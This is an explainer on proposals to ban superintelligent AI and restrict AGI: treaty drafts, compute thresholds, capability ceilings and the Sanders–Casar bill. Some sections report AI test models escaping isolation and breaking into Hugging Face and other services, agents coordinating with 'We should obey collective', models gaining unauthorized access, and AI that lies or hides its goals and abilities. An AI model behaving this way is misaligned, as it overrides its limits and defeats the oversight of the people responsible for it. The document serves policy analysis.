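# International nonproliferation of superintelligent AI: bans, incentives for states, and limiting AGI to allies

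## What would be forbidden, what would be restricted, and who proposes it

International nonproliferation of superintelligent AI is the idea that states should agree to ban the most powerful kind of AI for a period and restrict the next most powerful kind to a few holders. The word "nonproliferation" comes from nuclear policy, where it means stopping weapons from spreading to new holders. Applied to AI, it also includes banning something that nobody has built yet. In the fullest version, every state would forbid superintelligence, a small number of allied projects under tight security would hold AI that works at about the level of skilled people, and weaker systems would stay widely available. No such agreement is in force, and the most detailed plans differ on much of it.

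### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that does nearly all cognitive work, including AI research, about as well as skilled people do. Superintelligence, or ASI, means AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines it more strictly, as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, while *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) requires only nearly all. A treaty would have to choose between these definitions, because a system could outperform every living scientist and still fail at some unusual task. Systems could also exceed human ability by very different amounts. People might manage to check the work of a system a little better than the best researchers, but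 they could neither check nor contain a "wildly" superintelligent one.

The definition of AGI should include the ability to do AI research, because that ability could lead to superintelligence sooner. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI systems do the research that improves them, the feedback loop could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years.

Developers make these systems by training, an automated process that adjusts a set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs are good enough. A modern model has hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. No engineer writes them, and nobody can say with certainty from looking at them why a model made a particular choice. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, far more than running one copy does.

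A model's weights are stored in a file that can be copied like any other. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model offline, with no connection to the company that trained it. The company can cut off a customer who reaches its model over the internet, but it cannot disable or delete a stolen or published copy. Inspectors can count and seize chips, but they have no way to know whether they have found every copy of a file, so controls on weights have to work before the first copy gets out.

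### How close current systems are

No test measures the distance to AGI directly, and the best current scores are uneven. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, rebuilt its combined index so that 60 percent of the weight comes from private questions or hidden answers, which developers cannot train their models on. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the first results in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), and no model led all nine tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58 points and answered 68 percent of a set of very hard exam questions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led a test of scientific computer work with 63 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7 percent on a coding test of 132 tasks from real open-source projects, where a change counts only if the project's maintainers would accept it.

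Claude Fable 5.2 has since taken the lead, with 65 points, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. These systems can do a good deal of expert work but still often fail at other parts of it. An index of separate tasks cannot establish whether any of them could run a research program unaided, which is what would matter most for a ban. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median forecasts for the automation of AI research range from 2028 to 2033.

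### What each level is meant to prevent

The ban on superintelligence guards mainly against loss of control, in which AI pursues its own goals and people can no longer stop or correct it. Because training sets a model's weights automatically, nobody can adjust them by hand to give it a chosen goal. Scher and colleagues add that current models already lie to users and exploit unintended shortcuts, despite their developers' best efforts. People can recover from such failures in today's systems but might not be able to in a superintelligent one. The ban would also remove the prize in a race between states. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country with sole possession of superintelligence might win a "strategic monopoly" on power, enough to upset the nuclear balance, and that rivals who expected this could be tempted to attack its data centers first.

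Misuse is the main reason for restricting AGI. A terrorist group with a very capable model could design a biological weapon or attack a power grid, work that once needed the resources of a state. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but anyone who holds the weights can remove that training. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, which advises against publishing the weights of leading models partly for this reason. The group also fears that a hidden project could build on published weights. Its default forecast is that superintelligence would arrive only two months after AI that beats top human experts.

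The bottom level, which keeps weaker AI widely available, reduces what people would have to give up under the other two. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would leave existing AI applications in use and make exceptions for specialized systems such as self-driving cars. Broad access also matters politically, because many states would resist the concentration of power that would result if a handful of projects held all useful AI. The capability of these weaker systems still needs an upper limit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that employs Scher and his co-authors, warns in the *Summary* of its 2025 research on AI governance that openly releasing highly capable models would sharply raise the risk of misuse, because biological weapons are easier to make than to defend against.

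### Why one country cannot halt alone

A superintelligence that escaped control would endanger everyone, wherever it was built, so a government that stops its own companies removes the danger only if everyone else stops too. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain around six months, the time the nearest Chinese company would need to catch up. A pause by the United States and China together, with no enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years before the next developer caught up.

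They published that estimate in November 2025, and later measurements mostly support it. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026).

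In July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best American systems in one set of coding tests. The headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reflected the general reaction. Artificial Analysis ranked the model third in the world that month. It had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By then, British and American government testers had also found it significantly weaker than the newest leading models at hacking tasks, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

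Autumn readings point in different directions, partly because they measure different things:

- Across general abilities, Epoch AI puts the best open-weight models, meaning those whose developers publish the weights, four months behind closed ones on average since January 2026. Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models.
- In cyber abilities alone, the best open-weight model, the Chinese GLM-5.3, is six to seven months behind, as Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, calculates.
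- Bloomberg Intelligence sees a gap of only 3 percent in scores on a benchmark called LiveBench, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*.
- Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could grow to nine months as Washington tightens access to chips. That is a projection.

The LiveBench figure is the weakest guide, because a gap in scores can't be converted into months. Small gaps can also depend on the choice of questions. IT之家 reports that the lead of closed models over open ones grew from 3 points to 12 when Artificial Analysis switched to mostly private questions. Six months is a fair central estimate, and the argument does not depend on its being exact, because even 14 months would be short compared with the decade or more that advocates of a halt have in mind.

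The estimate measures how fast China catches up but gives little indication of how fast it would pull ahead. Three American security agencies said in September that Chinese developers had extracted abilities from American models by distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on it. If the agencies are right and American developers stopped advancing, those Chinese developers would have no stronger American models to copy, and their progress past that point could be slower than their progress up to it. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how long it would take to get from today's most advanced models to superintelligence. A halt by one country might therefore delay superintelligence by more than six months, but that country would have no say in what happened afterwards.

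Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed a more modest version in which democracies slow down by no more than their lead over China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a research scholar who studies Chinese AI, doubts that this would slow development much. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Tests kept showing China months behind, but each new worry about Chinese electricity, talent or data became a reason to get further ahead first. If Qian is right, the United States would slow down by less than its lead allows, and perhaps not at all.

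### The main proposals

In the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for a US-led coalition of democracies that would build superintelligence first and offer other countries a share of the benefits if they did not race. The coalition itself would have been under no ban. Scher and colleagues list his work among strategies to "race ahead while slowing opponents". Later plans kept the idea of offering benefits in return for restraint.

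Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They seek stability among rivals who do not trust each other, without relying on a treaty ban. Great powers would restrain one another by threatening sabotage, a condition they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They use nonproliferation more narrowly, to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track high-end chips much like uranium and protect the weights of advanced models from theft, and companies would build in safeguards against malicious use. Each state would keep strengthening its own economy and armed forces with AI.

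The MIRI draft of November 2025, by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, is the strictest of the three. The United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training runs above a set size, tracks AI chips, and restricts research that leads toward superintelligence. The halt would last until researchers knew how to make such systems safe, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would mean giving up useful technology and America's lead, and that parts of it could be open to authoritarian abuse. They also accept that the political will for it does not yet exist.

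"AI 2040: Plan A", published in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario whose six authors include Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher. AI Futures Project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction, in its *AI 2040* announcement. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The fullest explanation of the mechanism is Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor who is not a listed author. The two governments move nearly all AI chips into data centers that each side can audit. They then set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it at the same rate until the mid-2030s, when they pause at about the level of the most gifted humans. AI systems at that level, kept under heavy guard, then spend years working on how to make a superintelligence safe.

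### Where the proposals conflict

MIRI rejects deterrence by sabotage as a substitute for a halt. It argues that threats and attacks could themselves start a war, and that states which had given up on dominance might still build dangerous systems for economic reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, think governments will not stop seeking military advantage just because they are asked to, and that the ability to sabotage a rival's project already exists, with or without an agreement.

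MIRI and the AI Futures Project both want a verified deal between the United States and China, but they disagree about how to use the time it would provide. The AI Futures Project calls a complete stop "Plan S" and fears that it would collapse within about a decade, or that a hidden project would outlast it. It would rather use the years of cooperation to build better AI and have it work on safety. Scher and colleagues reply that early AGI may be unable to solve the safety problem, or may not be trustworthy enough to work on it. The choice depends on how long a treaty can hold and how much a human-level system would help. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the AI Futures Project's concession that Plan S is the better choice if the deal is stable and more capable systems would add little to safety.

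The proposals also differ on research. Scher and colleagues would restrict work on better algorithms, since these would make it possible to build dangerous AI with smaller, less visible groups of chips. Kokotajlo wants companies to be open about "everything but the model weights", as he told Axios' *First look* (2026), so that outsiders can check their work. A commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement objected that free publication could give the world an algorithm efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware. Another replied that Plan A does include significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress.

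None of these plans includes a middle level in which AGI is reserved for allies. Under the MIRI agreement there would be no AGI to reserve, because development would halt before any system could automate AI research. Under Plan A, Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek would build the most capable models alongside American ones, and everyone could use the models but not hold the weights. Aschenbrenner's coalition comes closest, but it did not include a ban on superintelligence. Combining such a ban with allies-only AGI would make it harder to get China to join. Astral Codex Ten explains that the AI Futures Project expects Beijing to sign partly because China is behind, so an enforced tie would favor it. A deal that reserved AGI for America and its allies would not offer China a tie, so its drafters would have to give China some other reason to join.

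## How a government might be persuaded to forbid superintelligence

An international ban needs at least one powerful government willing to stop its own companies. Its officials would have to believe that superintelligence is dangerous and see it as a threat to their own power. They would also need a policy that did not let a rival take the lead, and the legal authority to carry it out. In the United States, expert warnings and a series of accidents have persuaded some members of Congress, and a bill to prohibit superintelligence has been in committee since September 2026. President Donald Trump still prefers voluntary commitments.

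### Warnings, accidents and votes

Scientists began with open letters. In 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and industry leaders signed one asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not agree, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium, but none followed.

The signatories of the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence wanted to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support, according to *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who also signed, writes in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent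 AI, Before It's Too Late* that there were more than 800 prominent signatories.

Politicians were slow to act on the demand. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, announced a bill to ban superintelligence on September 3, 2026, more than ten months after the Statement. By then, he could cite accidents as well as predictions. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

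In July, OpenAI models being tested broke out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later acknowledged that the models had also got into four other public services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems, and Meta disclosed one. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, stressed that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had exchanged tens of thousands of messages, one of which read "We should obey collective." OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

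These events moved people who are not Sanders's usual allies. Ten House members from both parties cited escaped agents when urging their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Several employees of leading AI companies, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, endorsed the Sanders bill itself, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

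The accidents are good evidence that developers can lose track of their current systems, but weaker evidence about superintelligence. In Meta's case, a mistake in setting up the test gave the model internet access, and a regulator could respond to that sort of failure by requiring better test environments. Sanders argues that companies that are losing control of their current models should not make more advanced ones. He is probably right that containment gets harder as models become more capable, but a few accidents can't show how much harder.

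In December, Sanders added newer cases, listed in Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. He said that an OpenAI agent had hacked into Australia's healthcare system, and that Britain had suffered more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The British figure concerns people using AI as a weapon, which is a reason to restrict access to capable models. The Australian case, if Sanders describes it correctly, is closer to the loss of control that a ban is meant to prevent.

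Polls show widespread unease about AI. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans said there was at least a "moderate" risk of advanced AI destroying humanity. In a magazine column summarized in Інше ТВ's *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026), Sanders cited figures of 91 percent who think AI needs safeguards, 74 percent who distrust the heads of AI companies and 73 percent who fear that AI could threaten human survival. None of these figures measures support for a ban, since someone could hold all of those views and still prefer licensing. A useful poll would ask directly about a ban and mention what people might have to give up for it.

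Giella reports that voters in the November midterm elections passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centers, a result Sanders called "an unmistakable message." Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, gives a lower count, about 33 of roughly 45, and says that voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. On either count, the votes show that restricting the AI industry can be popular, but not that voters want to outlaw a kind of AI that does not exist yet.

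### The safety argument and the national-security argument

Advocates of a ban make two separate arguments to officials. One concerns safety and applies to everyone:

1. Nobody has a method for controlling AI that is far more capable than people.
2. Such a system could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down.
3. If it acted against human interests, people might have no chance to recover.
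4. Therefore, nobody should build it until researchers can show that they are able to control it.

Critics object that the danger is speculative, since there is no superintelligence to examine. Browne replies by comparing AI with the first nuclear test, in 1945. Some of the scientists feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated that this was extremely unlikely and went ahead. AI scientists have no such calculation, and many warn that the risk is serious.

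Browne's comparison is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the builders. It also exposes a weakness in the warnings, because nobody can calculate that the risk is high either. Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction within a few decades is an expert's judgment, with no record of similar events to check it against. Sanders told the Senate that he would "rather be safe than sorry," a principle that could justify banning almost anything new. It has more force here than usual, because a mistake could be permanent and experience with weaker systems might not reveal it in advance.

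The national-security argument appeals to a government's interest in its own survival:

1. A government keeps power only if it can direct, or at least stop, the strongest forces on its territory.
2. No government could rely on controlling a superintelligence, even one that its own companies had built.
3. A superintelligence beyond its control could overthrow it as well as defeat its enemies.
4. Therefore, a government protects itself by preventing anyone, including its own companies, from building one.

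Browne contrasts such a system with a nuclear weapon, which is hugely destructive but cannot improve itself, replicate or resist being shut down. He concludes that no state has an interest in anyone building superintelligence. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, a group that warns the public and policymakers about extinction risk, make a similar case in terms of American power. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, they describe an uncontrollable superintelligence as an "enemy from within" that could stage a coup.

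The case for a ban depends largely on whether people would fail to control superintelligence. Trump evidently assumes they would succeed. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said in September, as quoted in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A state has a strong reason to build superintelligence first if it could control the system, but gains nothing by being first if nobody could. An official who thinks the chances of control are about even might still take the risk, especially if a rival seemed close. To persuade that official, advocates have to show both that control is unlikely and that the rival can be stopped.

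Officials who doubt that AI would ever rebel might still worry about the companies building it. Leahy and Alfour quote the head of an AI company who says that AI companies themselves could threaten existing governments. A president might not want any private firm to own something more powerful than the army. But the president could respond by taking over the company instead of forbidding the technology, which would leave everyone else in danger.

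So far, the Trump administration has treated advanced AI as a security matter without accepting that it should be forbidden. In June 2026, Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary process for companies to share their leading models with the government before release. In September, he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Later that month, the Associated Press reported that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI and had signed a White House accord with six technology companies. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord has no legal force. It could make accidents less likely, but it does not commit any of the companies to stop short of superintelligence.

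Britain has also relied on cooperation. Browne points out that the country's AI Security Institute does research and can test models only when companies consent, so it could not stop anyone from building a dangerous system. He wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home and then form a coalition of states to ban it everywhere.

### What a ban would give up

Opponents also argue that a ban would forfeit medical progress and economic growth. Leahy and Alfour acknowledge that AI is valuable. They mention AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and has led to large advances in biology, and note that AI now does much of software development. But they reply that these benefits come from systems well short of superintelligence, and that a ban could leave those systems alone. Representative Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who wrote the bill with Sanders, also says that the bill would not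 pause all AI and that he looks forward to "medical breakthroughs."

That reply covers the benefits of existing AI but not those that only a superintelligence could deliver. A rough calculation can compare the loss of those benefits with the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths from the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a ban that delayed it by ten years would result in 600 million deaths, equal to 7.5 percent of the roughly 8 billion people now alive. Counting only those 8 billion, the ban would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 7.5 percentage points. If superintelligence would have prevented only a tenth of the deaths, a reduction of 0.75 points would be enough.

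Hinton's range of 10 to 20 percent is above both figures, but a ban would have to remove a large share of that risk to pass the harder test. A delay helps only if researchers use the time to make superintelligence safer, or if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened during those years. The calculation also leaves out economic growth, which would weaken the case for a ban, and future generations, which would greatly strengthen it. The losses from a ban grow for as long as it lasts. Sanders and Casar propose a permanent one, so if researchers learned how to control superintelligence, future patients would still depend on Congress to repeal the ban.

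The harms would begin sooner if a law also stopped work on ordinary advanced models. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* suggests that the Sanders bill could slow the release of more powerful tools to consumers. Hospitals and laboratories waiting for a better model would face the same delay, even if that model were far from superintelligent.

### Keeping a ban from helping China

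An official who accepts the danger and the cost may still expect China to continue development. Casar says that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, includes both statements. The statements could weaken industry resistance to a treaty, although the companies give up nothing until one exists.

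On November 30, Amodei went a little further than his September call to pace AI development, in an essay that Phillips (2026) describes in *Call Me A Radical*. Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using any new leading model in research to improve its successors. Amodei also wanted a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself, which drew immediate criticism from the industry.

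On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people." They wanted shared standards so that careful companies would not fall behind careless ones. Their limits would rise as safeguards improve, which is quite different from a prohibition, as TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* also points out. They expect companies to build superintelligence and want them to do it in stages.

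Leahy and Alfour try to answer the China objection by separating superintelligence from what they call its precursors, the chips, methods and weaker AI systems needed to build it. They think a country can safely forbid superintelligence without waiting for others, since an uncontrollable system would be no use to it. Because armies and businesses depend on the precursors, ControlAI would restrict those only through international agreements that take effect once enough countries have joined, so that no country has to go first.

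For that reason, the group opposes the ban on new American data centers that Sanders proposed earlier in 2026. Companies could move abroad or get more out of the data centers they already have. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate that training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, cost about $43,000 and that training an equivalent model now costs $73. A country that stopped building data centers would weaken itself without preventing superintelligence.

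A law that banned only superintelligence would not slow an American company until it was close to building it, so the law would give China little advantage before then. But the restriction might come too late, after companies had developed everything they needed for the final step. Restricting companies earlier would limit useful technology, which could give a rival an advantage. Because China is only months behind, early restrictions should be conditional on what it does.

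China would also have to be willing to forbid superintelligence. Leahy and Alfour acknowledge that Chinese companies such as Alibaba openly pursue it. Browne thinks that all governments should "in principle" be able to agree on a prohibition, because uncontrollable AI would cost every state its sovereignty. His argument holds only if China's government shares his view that nobody could control superintelligence. The AI dialogue that the two governments agreed to in September may help to establish this.

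### Who has the authority

On December 2, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. His speech did not change any law, and only the president can formally declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Trump's Executive Order 14409 instead rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

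Congress could override that order with a law. Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on September 23 as S. 5493, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. Neither bill has left committee. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Sanders plans to bring the bill back when the new Congress meets in January. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the original sponsors, wants her party to make a pause and a ban its priority from the first day.

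The new majority can decide which bills get a vote and summon company heads to testify. Sanders is due to chair the Senate committee on health, education and labor, where he can hold hearings, but his bill went to the Commerce Committee. Many Democrats may also prefer something milder. A bill that passed both chambers would need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. A ban during his presidency therefore seems unlikely unless he changes his mind, perhaps after a much worse accident.

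Less drastic bills might attract more support. S. 2938, which Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, would ban the deployment of advanced AI systems that have not gone through a federal evaluation program and fine violators at least $1 million a day. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June 2026, relies on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection.

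Rules on deployment have a serious gap, however, because a system capable of escaping could do so while its developer was still evaluating it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, before anyone had released them. A law meant to prevent loss of control therefore has to cover training and testing as well.

### What a domestic ban would contain

The Sanders–Casar bill would make it a crime to develop, deploy, acquire or distribute superintelligence, a term its sponsors have defined in more than one way. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary, includes any system that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The September 23 press release, published in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers instead to AI that exceeds human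 performance across most domains.

The ban's scope depends on its wording. The summary's definition would include AGI, and some prosecutors might argue that it already includes today's best models. Under the press release's wording, a system that matched skilled people but didn't surpass them could remain legal. Both versions also cover any AI capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the American government, which could include a system with only a few dangerous abilities.

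The bill also forbids systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics." According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify their own functions. Casar adds the capacity to develop new AI in place of human researchers, which would cover the feedback loop that worries Scher and colleagues. Deception is harder to use as a legal test because current models sometimes deceive people, so a literal reading could outlaw products that millions use. Regulators would have to decide how much and what kind of deception makes a system illegal.

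A cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts, would issue licenses. Companies would submit plans before developing an advanced system and obtain approval before releasing it. The department could order a dangerous system taken off the internet, altered or disabled, and would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

Development would pause while the government set all this up. The Standard reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold the department's head would adjust every year. Hawley's threshold is ten times higher, according to Congress Docket, a website that summarizes bills. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune the systems it covered, or deploy unreleased ones. The pause would end only when the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety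 rules, so a president who opposed the law would prolong the pause by leaving posts empty.

Conservative critics dislike how much power this would give Washington. Blaze Media's *Bern notice* accepts that the dangers deserve attention but warns that a single agency deciding which advanced systems may proceed could become politicized. The risk is real, particularly for rules as open to interpretation as the one on deception. Congress could reduce it by writing precise tests into the law and leaving less to officials, although such tests go out of date quickly. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach."

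People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could be banned from the AI industry for ten years. Companies could lose their authorization to operate and forfeit assets and intellectual property connected with the violation. The harshest sanction is the forced dissolution of a company, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty." Prison and dissolution make sense because fines might not deter a company that expects superintelligence to bring it enormous wealth. Such a company could treat even a fine of $1 million a day as a business expense.

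Punishment deters people only if they expect to be caught, and the engineers working on a forbidden project would probably be the first to notice it. Sanders and Casar do not list whistleblower protection among the measures in their summary, but a separate Senate bill, S. 1792, would fill much of that gap. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit employment discrimination against whistleblowers reporting AI security vulnerabilities*, it would protect workers who report security flaws that could let someone steal AI technology, violations of federal law, or a failure to respond to substantial dangers to the public. Congress could add those protections to a ban, along with a confidential way for engineers to report violations to the new department.

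## Where the line is drawn, how long it holds and when it lifts

A ban on superintelligence has to take effect before anyone builds one, so its drafters need a limit that a company would reach earlier. They can limit the size of a training run, as the MIRI draft does, or the ability of the finished system, as Plan A does. Training size is easier to measure, but the same amount of training produces a more capable model every year. A limit on ability avoids that problem, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

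### A limit on training size

The usual measure of a training run is FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations that the chips perform. Scher and colleagues use two main thresholds, which divide training runs into three bands:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must report a run before it starts and give inspectors access to the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and it may use only techniques on an approved list.
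- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Hobbyists are therefore unlikely to break the rules by accident.

Leading companies passed the upper threshold long ago. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. They compare it with the limits in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which were so low that the United States and other powers had to scrap dozens of warships.

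Existing models could stay in use, but developers could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. Many of these models have published weights, so governments cannot stop people from running them. Governments have a better chance of stopping large modifications, which take many more chips.

Counting operations also means that inspectors don't have to prove what a developer was trying to build. The MIRI draft defines superintelligence, for legal purposes, as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

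A limit based on size is simple, but size is only a rough guide to danger. A large model for medical research might be harmless, so the treaty's technical body could grant exemptions, even above the upper threshold. A small model might be more dangerous than its size suggests. Since OpenAI's o-series, developers have made models more capable by letting them do more computation on each question, and a limit on training does not count that computation.

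People could also do forbidden research with a model they already have. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. Governments would have to recheck that judgment before relying on it, because monitoring what a model is doing is much harder than noticing that someone is training a new one.

### A limit on ability

Plan A would limit how capable AI models can be. The American and Chinese governments would raise the limit together, then hold it near the level of the most gifted humans. A model above the limit would be illegal no matter how little computation went into it, so better training methods would not weaken the rule.

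The main difficulty is telling how close a model is to the ceiling. Current systems are much better at some tasks than others, so regulators would have to decide which abilities count. A developer could also overshoot the ceiling in a single training run and find out only afterwards. In a July interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo warned that a capable AI with the wrong goals might hide them until it no longer needed to. Such a system could presumably hide some of its abilities too.

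Plan A would make overshooting less likely by getting most progress from more computing power and holding back better methods, because governments can anticipate a larger data center but a new method may appear without warning.

Plan A's rule that companies publish everything except their weights would also help people in one country notice something alarming in another, and their government could then ask for a ban. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning while it works. Chinese regulators think the method is safe, but American regulators worry that a model could gain new abilities after passing its safety tests. The two presidents argue and threaten each other before agreeing to ban the method.

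The blog Planned Obsolescence, written by an employee of METR, which assesses the risks of advanced AI, supports this degree of openness. METR currently has to tell companies in advance why it needs each piece of information, so it can miss dangers it did not think to ask about. If everyone could see the research, outside scientists could look for problems freely, and regulators would not need to anticipate every loophole. The blog concedes that governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up very valuable trade secrets.

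A critic of the AI Futures Project plan objects that it has no procedure for deciding what to prohibit. The critic argues that leaving two presidents to fight it out is how rivals settle disputes without a treaty, and that either government might refuse to sign before it knew how later disputes would end. A co-author of the plan replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present situation, and invited better proposals.

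The critic is right that this is a serious gap. A simple default that would help is to bar companies from using a disputed method until both governments approve it. The MIRI draft already works this way for medium-sized training runs, because either country's inspectors can withhold approval. However, each government could hold up the other's companies for commercial reasons.

A treaty could also use both kinds of limit. Inspectors would examine training runs above a certain size, and tests of ability would determine which of those may continue. The MIRI draft includes a version of this, allowing its technical body to pause an approved run if the model began to show worrying abilities.

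### Why MIRI would also ban some research

A limit on size alone would leave companies free to pursue better methods, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research. The restrictions would cover work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips and on ways to spread training across many small sites, where inspectors might miss it.

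The treaty's technical body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must ban. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned work. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate modeling, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general ability.

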